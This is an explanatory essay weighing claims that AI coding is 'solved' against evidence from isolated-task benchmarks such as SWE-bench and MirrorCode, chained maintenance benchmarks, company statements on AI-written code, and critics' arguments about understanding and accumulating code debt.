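# Is coding solved? AI coding models on isolated tasks and on long software projects

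## What the dispute is about and how coding agents are tested

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until it declares a task done. Some people who build these agents think programming is already largely automated. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told Platformer that coding is effectively "solved" for the kind of work he does. Researchers who study agents on longer projects are less sure. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents make a series of changes to one codebase, each building on the last. They report that agents scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% on these series.

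Both sides can be right, because they describe different work. An isolated task is one change to a fixed copy of a human-written codebase, which the tester resets before the next task. In chained tasks, each change starts from the code the agent left after the previous change. Most published scores come from isolated tasks, so much of what the scores can mean depends on how those tests are run.

### What an agent does in one session

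A language model by itself only produces text. A program called a harness lets the model work on a computer. It gives the model the task description and a set of tools, runs the commands the model writes, and returns their output to the model. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the deliberately plain harness that the research group uses for its own tests. On each turn the model takes one action, such as searching the code for a word, and then sees the result. It has one tool for running shell commands and two for editing files. After every turn it gets a reminder of how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are left in its budget. The agent works in a container, an isolated Linux environment without network access. Epoch AI also deletes the project's history from after the problem was reported, so that the agent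 can't look up the human fix. An agent that exceeds its budget must submit whatever it has, though Epoch AI has seen this only in odd cases, such as a model stuck in a loop.

A score reflects both the model and its harness, and the harness can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of 300 programming tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

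### One SWE-bench task, step by step

SWE-bench is the best-known test of isolated tasks. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where many programmers keep and discuss their code. They made tasks from the 2,294 that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that made at least one failing test pass.

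To see how one of these tests works, suppose a scheduling library has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns text such as "1h30m" into a number of minutes. A user reports that "45m" makes it crash. This happens because the code sets the variable `hours` only when it finds the letter h, but uses it either way. The maintainers fixed this years ago and added a test to check that "45m" gives 45.

For the benchmark, the tester restores the codebase to its state before that repair. The agent receives this snapshot and the text of the user's report, but not the human fix or the new test. In the real benchmark, reports average 195 words and codebases 438,000 lines, while the human fix touches about 33 lines, so finding the right place is a large part of the job. In this example, the agent searches for the function, runs the failing call, reads the error message and adds a line that sets `hours`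 to zero at the start. It runs the call again, gets 45 and declares the task done. Its edit becomes a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.

The grading program then applies the patch to a clean copy of the snapshot, adds the maintainers' tests and runs two groups of them. Tests in the first group, labelled FAIL_TO_PASS, failed before the human fix and passed after it. The "45m" test is one of these. Tests in the second group, labelled PASS_TO_PASS, passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the patch has not broken behaviour that already worked. For example, "1h30m" must still give 90 and "2h" must still give 120. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests per task. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, so an agent that fixes "45m" but breaks "2h" fails the task. *Characterizing the Failure Modes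 of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) states that partial fixes, fixes that break something else and missing patches all score zero. The solve rate on SWE-bench is the share of tasks solved.

Then comes the reset. The next task loads another snapshot of human code, and nobody ever builds on the agent's patch.

Suppose the agent had fixed the bug differently, with a special case at the top of the function: if the text contains no h, strip the final m and return the number that is left. This version also passes every test. Later, a user asks for support for days, so that "2d30m" works. With the first fix, a programmer only has to add a few lines for the letter d. Those lines aren't enough with the second fix, because "2d30m" contains no h, so the special case strips the m and the function crashes trying to read "2d30" as a number. SWE-bench gives both fixes the same score because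 it doesn't test how easily the code can be changed later.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) base their criticism of isolated tests on this point in *SWE-CI*. Let c₀ be the starting code and c\* the code that the human developers eventually reached. In an isolated test, the requirement is derived once, from the difference between c₀ and c\*, and the agent gets one attempt. In their own test, the requirement at step i is derived from the difference between the agent's current code, cᵢ, and c\*. The agent's answer becomes cᵢ₊₁, which is compared with c\* in the next step, so a clumsy decision at step 2 is still in the code at step 10.

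Coding models have improved quickly on isolated tests. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench. OpenAI then had 93 software developers screen the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and in August 2024 it released the 500 remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them. By February 2026 the best score on those 500 tasks was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions.

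The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are mostly small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers who screened the 500 tasks expected 39% to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. They expected only three to take more than four hours. Nearly half of all the tasks come from the web framework Django. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. That would be very useful to anyone with a backlog of such issues, but it is only part of coding.

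### Maintenance

Software maintenance covers every change made after the first version, including fixes, new features, adaptation to new environments, and restructuring. Glass (2001), in *Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering*, attributes roughly 60% of maintenance costs to enhancement and 17% to correcting errors. *Software Maintenance*, a chapter in the standard guide SWEBOK, likewise puts work other than correction above 80%. Brand and Denain report nearly the opposite mix in SWE-bench Verified, where 87% of tasks are bug fixes and 9% are feature requests. The comparison is inexact because a share of tasks is not a share of cost. Each SWE-bench task is a piece of maintenance, but the benchmark leaves out most enhancement work and does not test a series of changes to the same software.

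Critics of the "solved" view often add that most of the money spent on software goes to maintenance. Chen and colleagues put it at 60% to 80% of a system's lifetime cost, citing a classic book by the software engineer Frederick Brooks. Glass gives a range of 40% to 80%, with an average of 60%, in a magazine column that lists such facts without the data behind them. The blog post *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) uses data on IBM mainframe software to argue that the high figure is folklore, and adds that most software is not maintained for very long. Part of the disagreement may be about which programs to count, since an average over all software includes the many programs that their owners soon drop. The line between development and maintenance has also blurred, since companies now often release a deliberately partial version and add to it over time, as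 *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* points out. Maintenance seems to be a large cost for systems that last, but the 60-to-80% figure is old and too uncertain to rely on heavily.

A separate claim, that software gets harder to change as it ages, matters more here. It goes back to Meir Lehman, who studied the development of IBM's operating system OS/360. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) drew several "laws" from data on about twenty releases of that system. Under the first, a system that people use keeps changing until it becomes cheaper to freeze it and build a new one. Under the second, its disorder grows unless someone does specific work to limit it. Most OS/360 releases added fewer than about 400 modules (the system's building blocks). Of the three that added more, one needed an unplanned clean-up release afterwards, and the other two brought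 delays and disappointing performance. The system split in two after one of those two releases.

Later research supports some of these laws better than others. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) reviewed four decades of studies in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*. Continuing change held up in all nine of the main open-source studies they tabulate, but increasing complexity failed in most of them. In Linux, for example, the average complexity of a function fell over the years, although this was because developers kept adding small functions that lowered the average. The second law is also hard to refute because it makes an exception for projects whose maintainers work to limit complexity, and a project that stays easy to change may be one of those. Codebases therefore do not inevitably decay. For coding agents, the relevant question is whether they do that restructuring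 work when their task does not ask for it.

### What "solved" can mean

Coding is "solved" in the least demanding sense if a model can write the code someone asks for. SWE-bench measures this fairly directly, at least for small requests with clear descriptions.

Saying that the model can do so without human review is a bigger claim. A team might have agents write all of its code and still read every line before release. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Cherny described Claude Code as fully writing and reviewing its own code, which goes some way towards the bigger claim. A score on hidden tests cannot show that human review is unnecessary, because reviewers also look for things that no test covers, such as whether the next programmer will understand the change.

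"Solved" could also mean that a model can keep a system working for years while its users, environment and requirements change. Only chained tasks or long observation of real projects can show that. It could also mean that a model can decide what to build, but few people in the dispute claim this. In remarks that Fortune (2026) published in February, Cherny counts "figuring out what to build" as the fun part of his job. According to LeadDev's summary, he thinks people are left with directing agents, understanding users and choosing what to make. The current disagreement is about review and long-term maintenance.

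### Level, growth and reliability

"Outpaced", like "solved", is ambiguous. The claim that the ability to write code has outpaced the ability to maintain it can mean that there is a gap in level, with models scoring lower on chained tasks than on isolated ones at a given date. It can also mean that there is a gap in growth, with scores on chained tasks rising more slowly from one generation of models to the next. The drop that Deng and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.6, from over 80% to 38.03%, is a gap in level among models of early 2026.

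Agents that score lower on chained tasks than on isolated ones are not necessarily improving more slowly at them. Suppose isolated scores rise from 70% to 80% in a year while chained scores rise from 20% to 38%. The agents are still 42 points worse at chained work, but they gained 18 points there and only 10 on isolated tasks. There is some evidence that this could be happening. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies on long series of changes and found that each company's newer models always beat its older ones, with markedly larger gains among those released in 2026. They did not compare these gains with the same models' gains on isolated tasks, so we can't tell from their results which improved faster. Even that comparison would need care, because a score near 100% has little room to rise.

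Capability and reliability also need separate measures. Capability is what a model can do on a task at its best, or on a typical single try. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds over repeated tries and long series of dependent changes. Suppose two agents each face ten tasks. One solves the same five every time, while the other solves each of the ten on half of its tries. Both average 50% on a single try. With enough retries and a way to recognise a correct answer, the second agent can finish all ten tasks, while the first never gets past five. But a user can safely skip checking only the first agent's work, and only on the five tasks it always solves. Brand and Denain recommend single-try scores as the closest to what users of tools such as Claude Code experience, though the average alone would not distinguish these two agents.

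Small differences in reliability become large over a series of changes. If an agent has a 95% chance of making each change without breaking anything, and the chances are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making 20 changes without breaking anything. At 99% per change, the figure is about 82%. A modest gain on isolated tasks could therefore produce a large gain on chained ones, and a low score on chained tasks does not by itself prove that an agent's code is getting worse as it goes.

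Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because a bug from the third change may still be in the code at the tenth. Chen and colleagues measure the outcome directly with a zero-regression rate, the share of projects that an agent carries through the whole series of changes without causing a regression (breaking behaviour that worked before). Most of the 20 models they tested stayed below 25%, and only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus line, got above 50%.

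## The case that coding is largely solved

The best-known statement of the case comes from Boris Cherny, who told the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky in February 2026 that "coding is largely solved", as Wilson (2026) reports in *Coding Is Solved. Now What?*. Cherny had not edited code by hand since November 2025, and was shipping 10 to 30 pull requests a day that Claude Code had written.

Cherny has since said that people take the line out of context and that he meant only "the kinds of coding that I do". In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he explained that the products he works on are fairly new, with small and simple codebases. NASA and other large customers have big, complicated codebases, and for them, he said, "it's not solved yet; the model still makes mistakes". *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that he was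 still checking the code in February. "I don't think we're at the point where you can be totally hands-off," he said, especially with programs that many people run.

Cherny also uses "coding" in a narrow sense. He told Platformer that he used to spend perhaps half of his day typing code and the other half talking to users, planning, debugging and thinking through how something works. He counts the second half as engineering, not coding. But debugging and working out how existing code behaves are a large part of maintenance, so a person could accept his claim as he defines it and still think that maintenance is far from solved.

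Together, statements from Cherny and his company make a broader argument. Models already write nearly all the code at a leading AI lab. In about two years, their scores on isolated tasks rose from low to almost perfect, and agents now finish builds that would take a person weeks. Models still make mistakes, but more tests, more review by other models and more computing can catch them. The only work left for people is choosing what to build.

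### Who writes the code

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its production codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing put the share at over 90% (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). According to Infobae's October report on the filing, this was Claude's share of code contributions in September, and engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

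Cherny thinks his team is an early indicator for the whole profession. At a talk for the start-up programme Y Combinator, he asked who had Claude Code write all of their code, and about half the room raised their hands. Only one person out of a couple of hundred had a model write none. But these companies had only a few people each, so most of them probably have the same kind of small, new codebase as Cherny's own team. Claude Code accounted for 4% of commits (saved changes) to all public code on GitHub in February, according to *Head of Claude Code* in Lenny's Newsletter.

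Anthropic largely concedes the objection that more code does not mean more working software. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In an internal poll of 130 staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had sustainably doubled the pace of development.

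The two figures in the filing are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of 45 times the 2024 volume, the other 10% would be four and a half times what an engineer contributed in 2024, yet it would come from people who say they hardly type code any more. Either Claude's share is well above 90%, or the two figures count different things.

Anthropic replies that it does not reward people for lines of code, and that its staff produce more because AI systems write more of it. The slower growth in overall pace doesn't refute this, since research also has to wait for computing power and training runs. The company also has some evidence on quality. Over the year to mid-2026, its staff corrected or took over from Claude less and less often, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another Claude model judged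 whether the tasks succeeded, as the personal wiki jc-aiwiki points out.

The most relevant evidence on maintenance comes from Anthropic's report on writing code that another engineer can understand and build on. In a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, the company says that the gap between humans and AI in this area "persists, but is closing fast". Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed. That is a striking change in half a year, but it is based on the impressions of people whose employer sells the model.

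The same commercial interest affects most of the evidence in this part of the argument, and Anthropic was about to sell shares when it published the October figures. That alone is not enough reason to dismiss the figures.

A company can be sued over false statements in a share registration, and the cautious sentence in the September system card is unlikely to help sales. Cherny also told Fortune that companies should check for themselves by running internal "shootouts", in which one team gets Claude Code and another does not, and comparing delivery speed, security and polish. This comparison would be better evidence than any count of lines of code, particularly if the company kept measuring for a year or two after delivery.

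### Scores on isolated tasks

In less than two years, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% to the 95.5% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5. R&D World (2026) collected the figures below from the labs' own documents in June 2026. SWE-bench Pro is a similar but harder benchmark that requires larger code changes and uses the same all-or-nothing grading.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
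|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 58.6% |

Progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.52 points over Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the smallest step in the series in Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026). The score for Opus 4.8 shows that progress had not plateaued.

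A score of 95% is hard to interpret, though, because OpenAI had already dropped the benchmark over faulty tests and leaked solutions. If a test wrongly rejects correct code, a model that passes it may be reproducing a fix it saw in training. Newer benchmarks give models less opportunity to do this, and the gains on them are also large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, up from 10.3% for its predecessor, Sonnet 5. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on another coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%.

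So the improvement is real, and memorised answers can't easily explain all of it. But models are near the ceiling only on the old benchmark, not on its replacements. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change is good enough to merge, the leading model in November, Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%.

### Large builds

High scores on small tasks don't show whether an agent can build a large program. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed a benchmark called MirrorCode to test this. The agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run on any input, so it can compare outputs and revise its own version until they match.

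Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate environment for grading. This environment does not contain the original program, so the new one can't call it. The grader checks that both programs give exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the agent has never seen 34% of these tests, so it can't pass them all by storing the answers in a table. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and compression.

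Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests but failed on an edge case in a niche command for dates, so they do not count as solved under the strict rule. A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

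The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), quoted the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.7, so 56% probably understates what agents can do in December. Models may have rebuilt some programs from memory, because the programs are open source and were probably in their training data. But Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised.

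MirrorCode is probably the best evidence for the "solved" view, because its developers don't sell a coding tool and the agent has to choose a structure for the whole program, then work for hours or days on code that it wrote itself. But the task is easier in two ways than maintaining a real system. The agent can check any question about correct behaviour against the original program and get an exact, immediate answer, whereas a team updating payroll software for a new tax law has no finished program to compare its work with. The requirements also stay fixed, so the agent never has to add a feature halfway through that its design can't accommodate.

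Those who think coding is largely solved can answer that plenty of paid work does have such a reference. In a migration, which moves a system to a new language, framework or version, the old code shows what the new code should do. According to tokenfeed, the payment company Stripe reported that, in a codebase of 50 million lines of Ruby, Claude Fable 5 finished in a day a migration that would have taken a team over two months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who completed a 680,000-line migration in less than a day. By November, Anthropic was describing some of its own migrations with Fable 5.2 as "otherwise-infeasible" (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Cherny's main example is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript.

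The Stripe case matters because it comes from the kind of large codebase that Cherny excluded from his claim. But it is a customer's account of a vendor's product, and we can't infer much from the migration time about how often the new code broke in the following months.

Anthropic also tested a task closer to everyday maintenance by asking Opus 5.5 to cut loading times on every page of a web application. The model succeeded 39 times out of 40. The older Opus 5 made smaller improvements and also changed the application's behaviour. If that difference holds outside the company's own test, newer models are getting better at preserving working behaviour, which is a large part of maintenance. Even in this test, though, the existing application defined what had to stay the same.

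For open-ended work, a team can try to build its own reference by having agents write tests for everything the software does now, before they change any of it. These tests protect existing behaviour but are less help with new behaviour, where somebody still has to decide what is correct.

### Catching the remaining errors

Cherny's view of Claude Code as a product that reviews and security-scans its own code assumes that models can catch most of other models' mistakes. Models can find some hard bugs. In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company would normally have expected this to take two or three days. But that bug had already caused crashes, and a reviewer has to notice problems before they cause any trouble. A model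 that reviews code from a similar model may also miss the same kinds of mistakes.

Formal verification is a stronger check than testing, which tries one input at a time. A program checks a mathematical proof that the code has a certain property for every input the proof covers. Writing these proofs used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, for example, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*).

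These proofs could be especially helpful for maintenance. A team can rerun the proof checker after each change, and the proof will fail if the change has broken a proved property. That would make regressions in those properties very hard to miss, however many changes an agent makes. But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. For example, one of the October proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It does not show that the library does what its users want or that it is easy to change.

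More computing can also help, most clearly when an agent can make several attempts and a reliable check picks out a good one. Extra attempts are therefore most useful where tests or proofs already clearly define what counts as correct. Having a model work harder on a single attempt has limits. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at the maximum setting, where it scored lower than at the cheaper setting just below.

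### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of production code within six months, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic said that its own share had passed 90%. In mid-2026 the company's leadership put the figure above 90% if it included scripts and experimental code, and above 80% for production code alone, according to The Decoder. On the stricter count, the forecast seems to have come true at Anthropic up to a year late. It was still a good forecast of the direction, but Amodei was talking about code in general, not code at one company that makes the tool.

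In January 2026 he made the bolder forecast that models might do most or all of software engineering, end to end, within six to twelve months. That period ends in January 2027, and the evidence so far suggests that only part of the forecast will come true. Models write most of the code at Anthropic, but in September the company's system card described Opus 5.5 as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

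Neither result directly tests the forecast, since the system card is about AI research and some of Epoch AI's tasks are not programming. Someone who shares Amodei's view could also say that the first forecast came true late and the second may too. Cherny also expects the need for human expertise to fade. He said in February that engineers still have to understand the underlying principles, but "in a year or ..."

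## The case that maintaining software is not solved

People who reject the claim that coding is solved tend to give two reasons, often together. The conceptual reason is that writing code was never the main difficulty, so doing it well solves a smaller problem than it seems. The empirical reason is that agents write good single changes, but errors and poor structure accumulate when each change builds on the last.

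The two views are independent. Even if agents' code never got worse as they changed it, a company would still have to decide what it wanted and take responsibility for the result. And agents could be bad at making the twentieth change to a program even if developing software involved only writing code.

### Writing code was never the hard part

Ewerlöf (2026) defends the conceptual objection at length in *Coding is NOT solved*, an essay that drew more than 470 comments in September 2026 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Ewerlöf treats code as a by-product of reaching clarity, and argues that code has become cheap to create but that most of the cost of running software at scale lies in maintenance, reliability, security and similar work. In finance, healthcare, aviation and most other industries that pay software engineers, a mistake can lose money, kill people or end in court,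 so somebody has to answer for it. A model can't, because nobody can fine or imprison it, so the responsibility falls to people. Ewerlöf holds that "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand", so owners must understand the code they run, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Ewerlöf allows exceptions for personal tools, proofs of concept, throwaway automation and software built to attack others. For other software, how closely people should study the code depends on how much risk they can tolerate. That tolerance varies with the number of users, how far one failure can spread and how soon the team would notice it.

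The weakest step in Ewerlöf's argument is the inference that whoever is accountable for software must understand it. A hospital director is accountable for software on the wards without having read it, and programmers rely every day on compilers and libraries they have never opened. They can do this because the software rarely fails and somebody else can repair it. Ewerlöf's conclusion therefore needs a further premise, which the essay mentions almost in passing, that the AI will "inevitably" fail and a person will then have to fix the system. How often agents fail and whether another agent could do the repair are empirical questions. Ewerlöf also claims, from personal experience, that models do not yet reliably make code do even what it is supposed to do, and that claim needs empirical testing too.

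Mastykarz (2026), a developer advocate at Microsoft, concedes much more in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*. Mastykarz thinks models are getting close to turning any clear specification into working software. But when someone in a large company asks for a new button, an engineer has to find out, before writing any code, which service should own the function, whether a suitable interface already exists, why nobody built the button before, which security rules apply and how the change will affect other systems. Mastykarz lists eight such questions, and very few of them are about code. Mastykarz divides software engineering into four layers (the business objective, product design, technical design and implementation) and thinks models are becoming exceptionally good at implementation.

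Others divide the work in a similar way. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), in a discussion of how developers lose track of their systems, expects agents to hold the engineering knowledge and people to hold the knowledge of the organisation. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison said on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in November that typing out code is the only one of an engineer's responsibilities that is fading. In *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (2026), he lists among the remaining responsibilities judging what is worth building, weighing trade-offs, and making software fast and secure.

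Cherny uses "coding" in a narrow sense and could agree with much of this, so here the two sides mostly disagree about what the word means. They may differ more about the future. Mastykarz describes a progression in which compilers automated the writing of machine code, frameworks automated infrastructure, and models are now automating implementation. Nothing in that history suggests that automation will stop there. An agent can already search a codebase for an existing interface, and it can look up who owns a service if the company keeps a record, but it can't look up why a manager turned the button down four years ago if only the manager remembers. The objection is therefore strongest in organisations that have written little down, and it should weaken as they write down more.

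### Does anyone have to understand the code?

In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur made a more careful case that programmers need to understand their software. He argued that programming means building a theory, by which he meant a grasp of why the program is the way it is and how it could meet a new demand. Naur thought that programmers hold this theory in their minds, and that code and documentation cannot fully express it.

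Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies the idea to teams that use AI. Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds cognitive debt, which is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, which is the lack of any record of goals, constraints and reasons. AI may reduce technical debt while increasing the other two. One student team in a course Storey taught got stuck in the eighth week because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

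Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?* argues that programmers rarely had to think of understanding code as separate work, because it is hard to write code that works without understanding it. It adds that programmers can now use agents to produce working code they don't understand.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people know their own code better than code they produce with a model. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers, each wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with a chat model. The researchers then planted faults in both methods, such as a plus changed to a minus, for the participants to find. On average, participants finished 20% faster in their handwritten code and found 11% more of the faults. Comprehension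 fell significantly among those who had relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task.

That is a modest gap, and the experiment used a small, older model and tasks of one method each, which is far from current practice. The gap could be wider with agents that edit many files at once. Oertel and colleagues cite another experiment in which 54 students built websites, and those who used a coding agent did much worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Neither experiment shows that the lost understanding does harm. It may not matter much that users can't find the planted fault if an agent can find it in a few seconds.

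Naur's readers disagree about what his claim implies for agents. According to *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026), a model cannot learn the theory of a program, so the programmer must continue to hold it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues instead that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory must be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect, run and check it. If so, researchers could test Naur's claim by giving an agent only the code and measuring how long it can keep changing the program successfully.

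### What could refute the conceptual objection

No coding score could refute Mastykarz's argument. A score of 100% on every benchmark would show only that a model can produce the code people ask for, and he nearly grants that already.

It would be hard to insist that owners must understand their code if some companies ran important products for five years without anyone reading the code, and did no worse on outages, repair times and the cost of new features than similar companies whose engineers did read it. In the meantime, Storey lists signs of trouble that an observer could look for: developers who are reluctant to touch the system, changes with unexpected effects, newcomers who can't get up to speed, and a team that depends on one or two people who know how everything works. The best evidence against Mastykarz would be agents that take a vague request inside a large, old company, find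 the answers to all eight questions themselves, and deliver something that the affected teams accept.

*Understanding is the new bottleneck* (Litt, 2026) gives two reasons people may want to understand code, which are to verify it and to take part in the project. Agents are getting better at verifying code for them. But each round of work with an agent begins with a person's idea for what to do next, and people who don't know how the system works are less able to come up with one. How much people should take part in making their software is partly a question of what they value, so better agents would not settle this version of the objection.

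### Errors and poor structure pile up

Researchers who build chained-task benchmarks make an empirical objection that does not depend on what people understand. They start by granting that agents can solve many single tasks.

They argue first that resetting the code between isolated tasks hides how an agent's change affects later work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, point out that in continuing maintenance, each change becomes part of the code that the next one must build on. *ChainSWE* (2026) describes real maintenance as a stream of related fixes to code that the same developer has just modified.

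The second premise is that pass rates can stay level while code becomes harder to extend, as *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) argues. If both premises are true, success on isolated tasks overstates how well agents can maintain a system.

One of the problems in *SlopCodeBench* shows how this could happen. The agent has to build a tool that searches source code, in five steps:

1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or simple text patterns.
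2. It must also handle JavaScript and C++.
3. It must find code by its grammatical structure, not just its text.
4. It gets more elaborate search rules and can repair what it finds.
5. It must support Go, Rust and Java as well.

An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program can pass step 1 easily, but it will have to rewrite much of its work at steps 2 and 5, which it could have avoided by putting all language-specific code behind a common interface. At each step the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but not the conversation that produced that code, so the setup is close to the test of Naur's claim described above.

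Pan and colleagues distinguish two ways earlier work can hurt later work. Code debt is code that passes its tests but is harder to build on. An inherited failure is a test from an earlier task that already fails when the next task begins. The special-case fix to `parse_duration` was code debt. If the agent had instead broken the parsing of "2h" without anyone noticing, the next agent would have inherited a failure that its task did not mention. Better design would help with code debt, and rerunning the old tests before finishing each task would help with inherited failures.

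If the objection is right, an agent given the same task and hidden tests should succeed less often in code it has already changed than in the developers' code. The two versions are identical at the first task of a series, so the gap should be absent there and tend to grow as the series gets longer. Each further change should also take more work, as complexity builds up in a few overgrown functions and duplicated code spreads. When the agent's code passes every earlier test, the gap should remain if code debt is the main cause and disappear if inherited failures are.

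If an agent did equally well from either starting point over long series, that would be strong evidence against the objection. A gap in the predicted direction would be harder to interpret, because the comparison favors the human side. Pan and colleagues keep only sequences in which the developers' own patches pass all the tests that still apply. A gap would therefore show that agents fall short of this selected human work, but not necessarily of an ordinary team's work.

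### Replies from working programmers

One reply to Ewerlöf's essay from programmers on Hacker News was that people do not fully understand their code either. Storey accepts this, and cites classic case studies in which no single developer understood all of a large system. Most programmers have also been puzzled by code they wrote years earlier.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete understanding, but Storey asks only that a team share enough understanding to make changes safely. On this view, the new problem is that understanding can now fall behind quickly, and that this is hard to notice. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describe a similar problem, in which agents produced changes faster, and in larger pieces, than reviewers could properly inspect.

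The other reply is that models can produce tests, fuzzers and traces on a scale no human team could match. A fuzzer feeds a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks, and a trace records what a running system did at each step. With enough of these, a team might not need to read the code. Some developers in the same practitioner study already have an agent find and repair bugs in code that nobody understands, and rely on regression tests to check the result.

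In *What does it mean to understand what we built?*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, offers a principle behind this practice. Brooker thinks people should aim to understand how the finished system behaves, not its code. For example, the rule that a database query must never return data from an unfinished transaction depends on the code as a whole, not on any single line. Other behaviour appears only when all the parts run together, such as an overload that continues after its cause has gone. Reading the code is a poor way to predict failures like these, so a team with good measuring tools could understand its system better than a team that had read every line.

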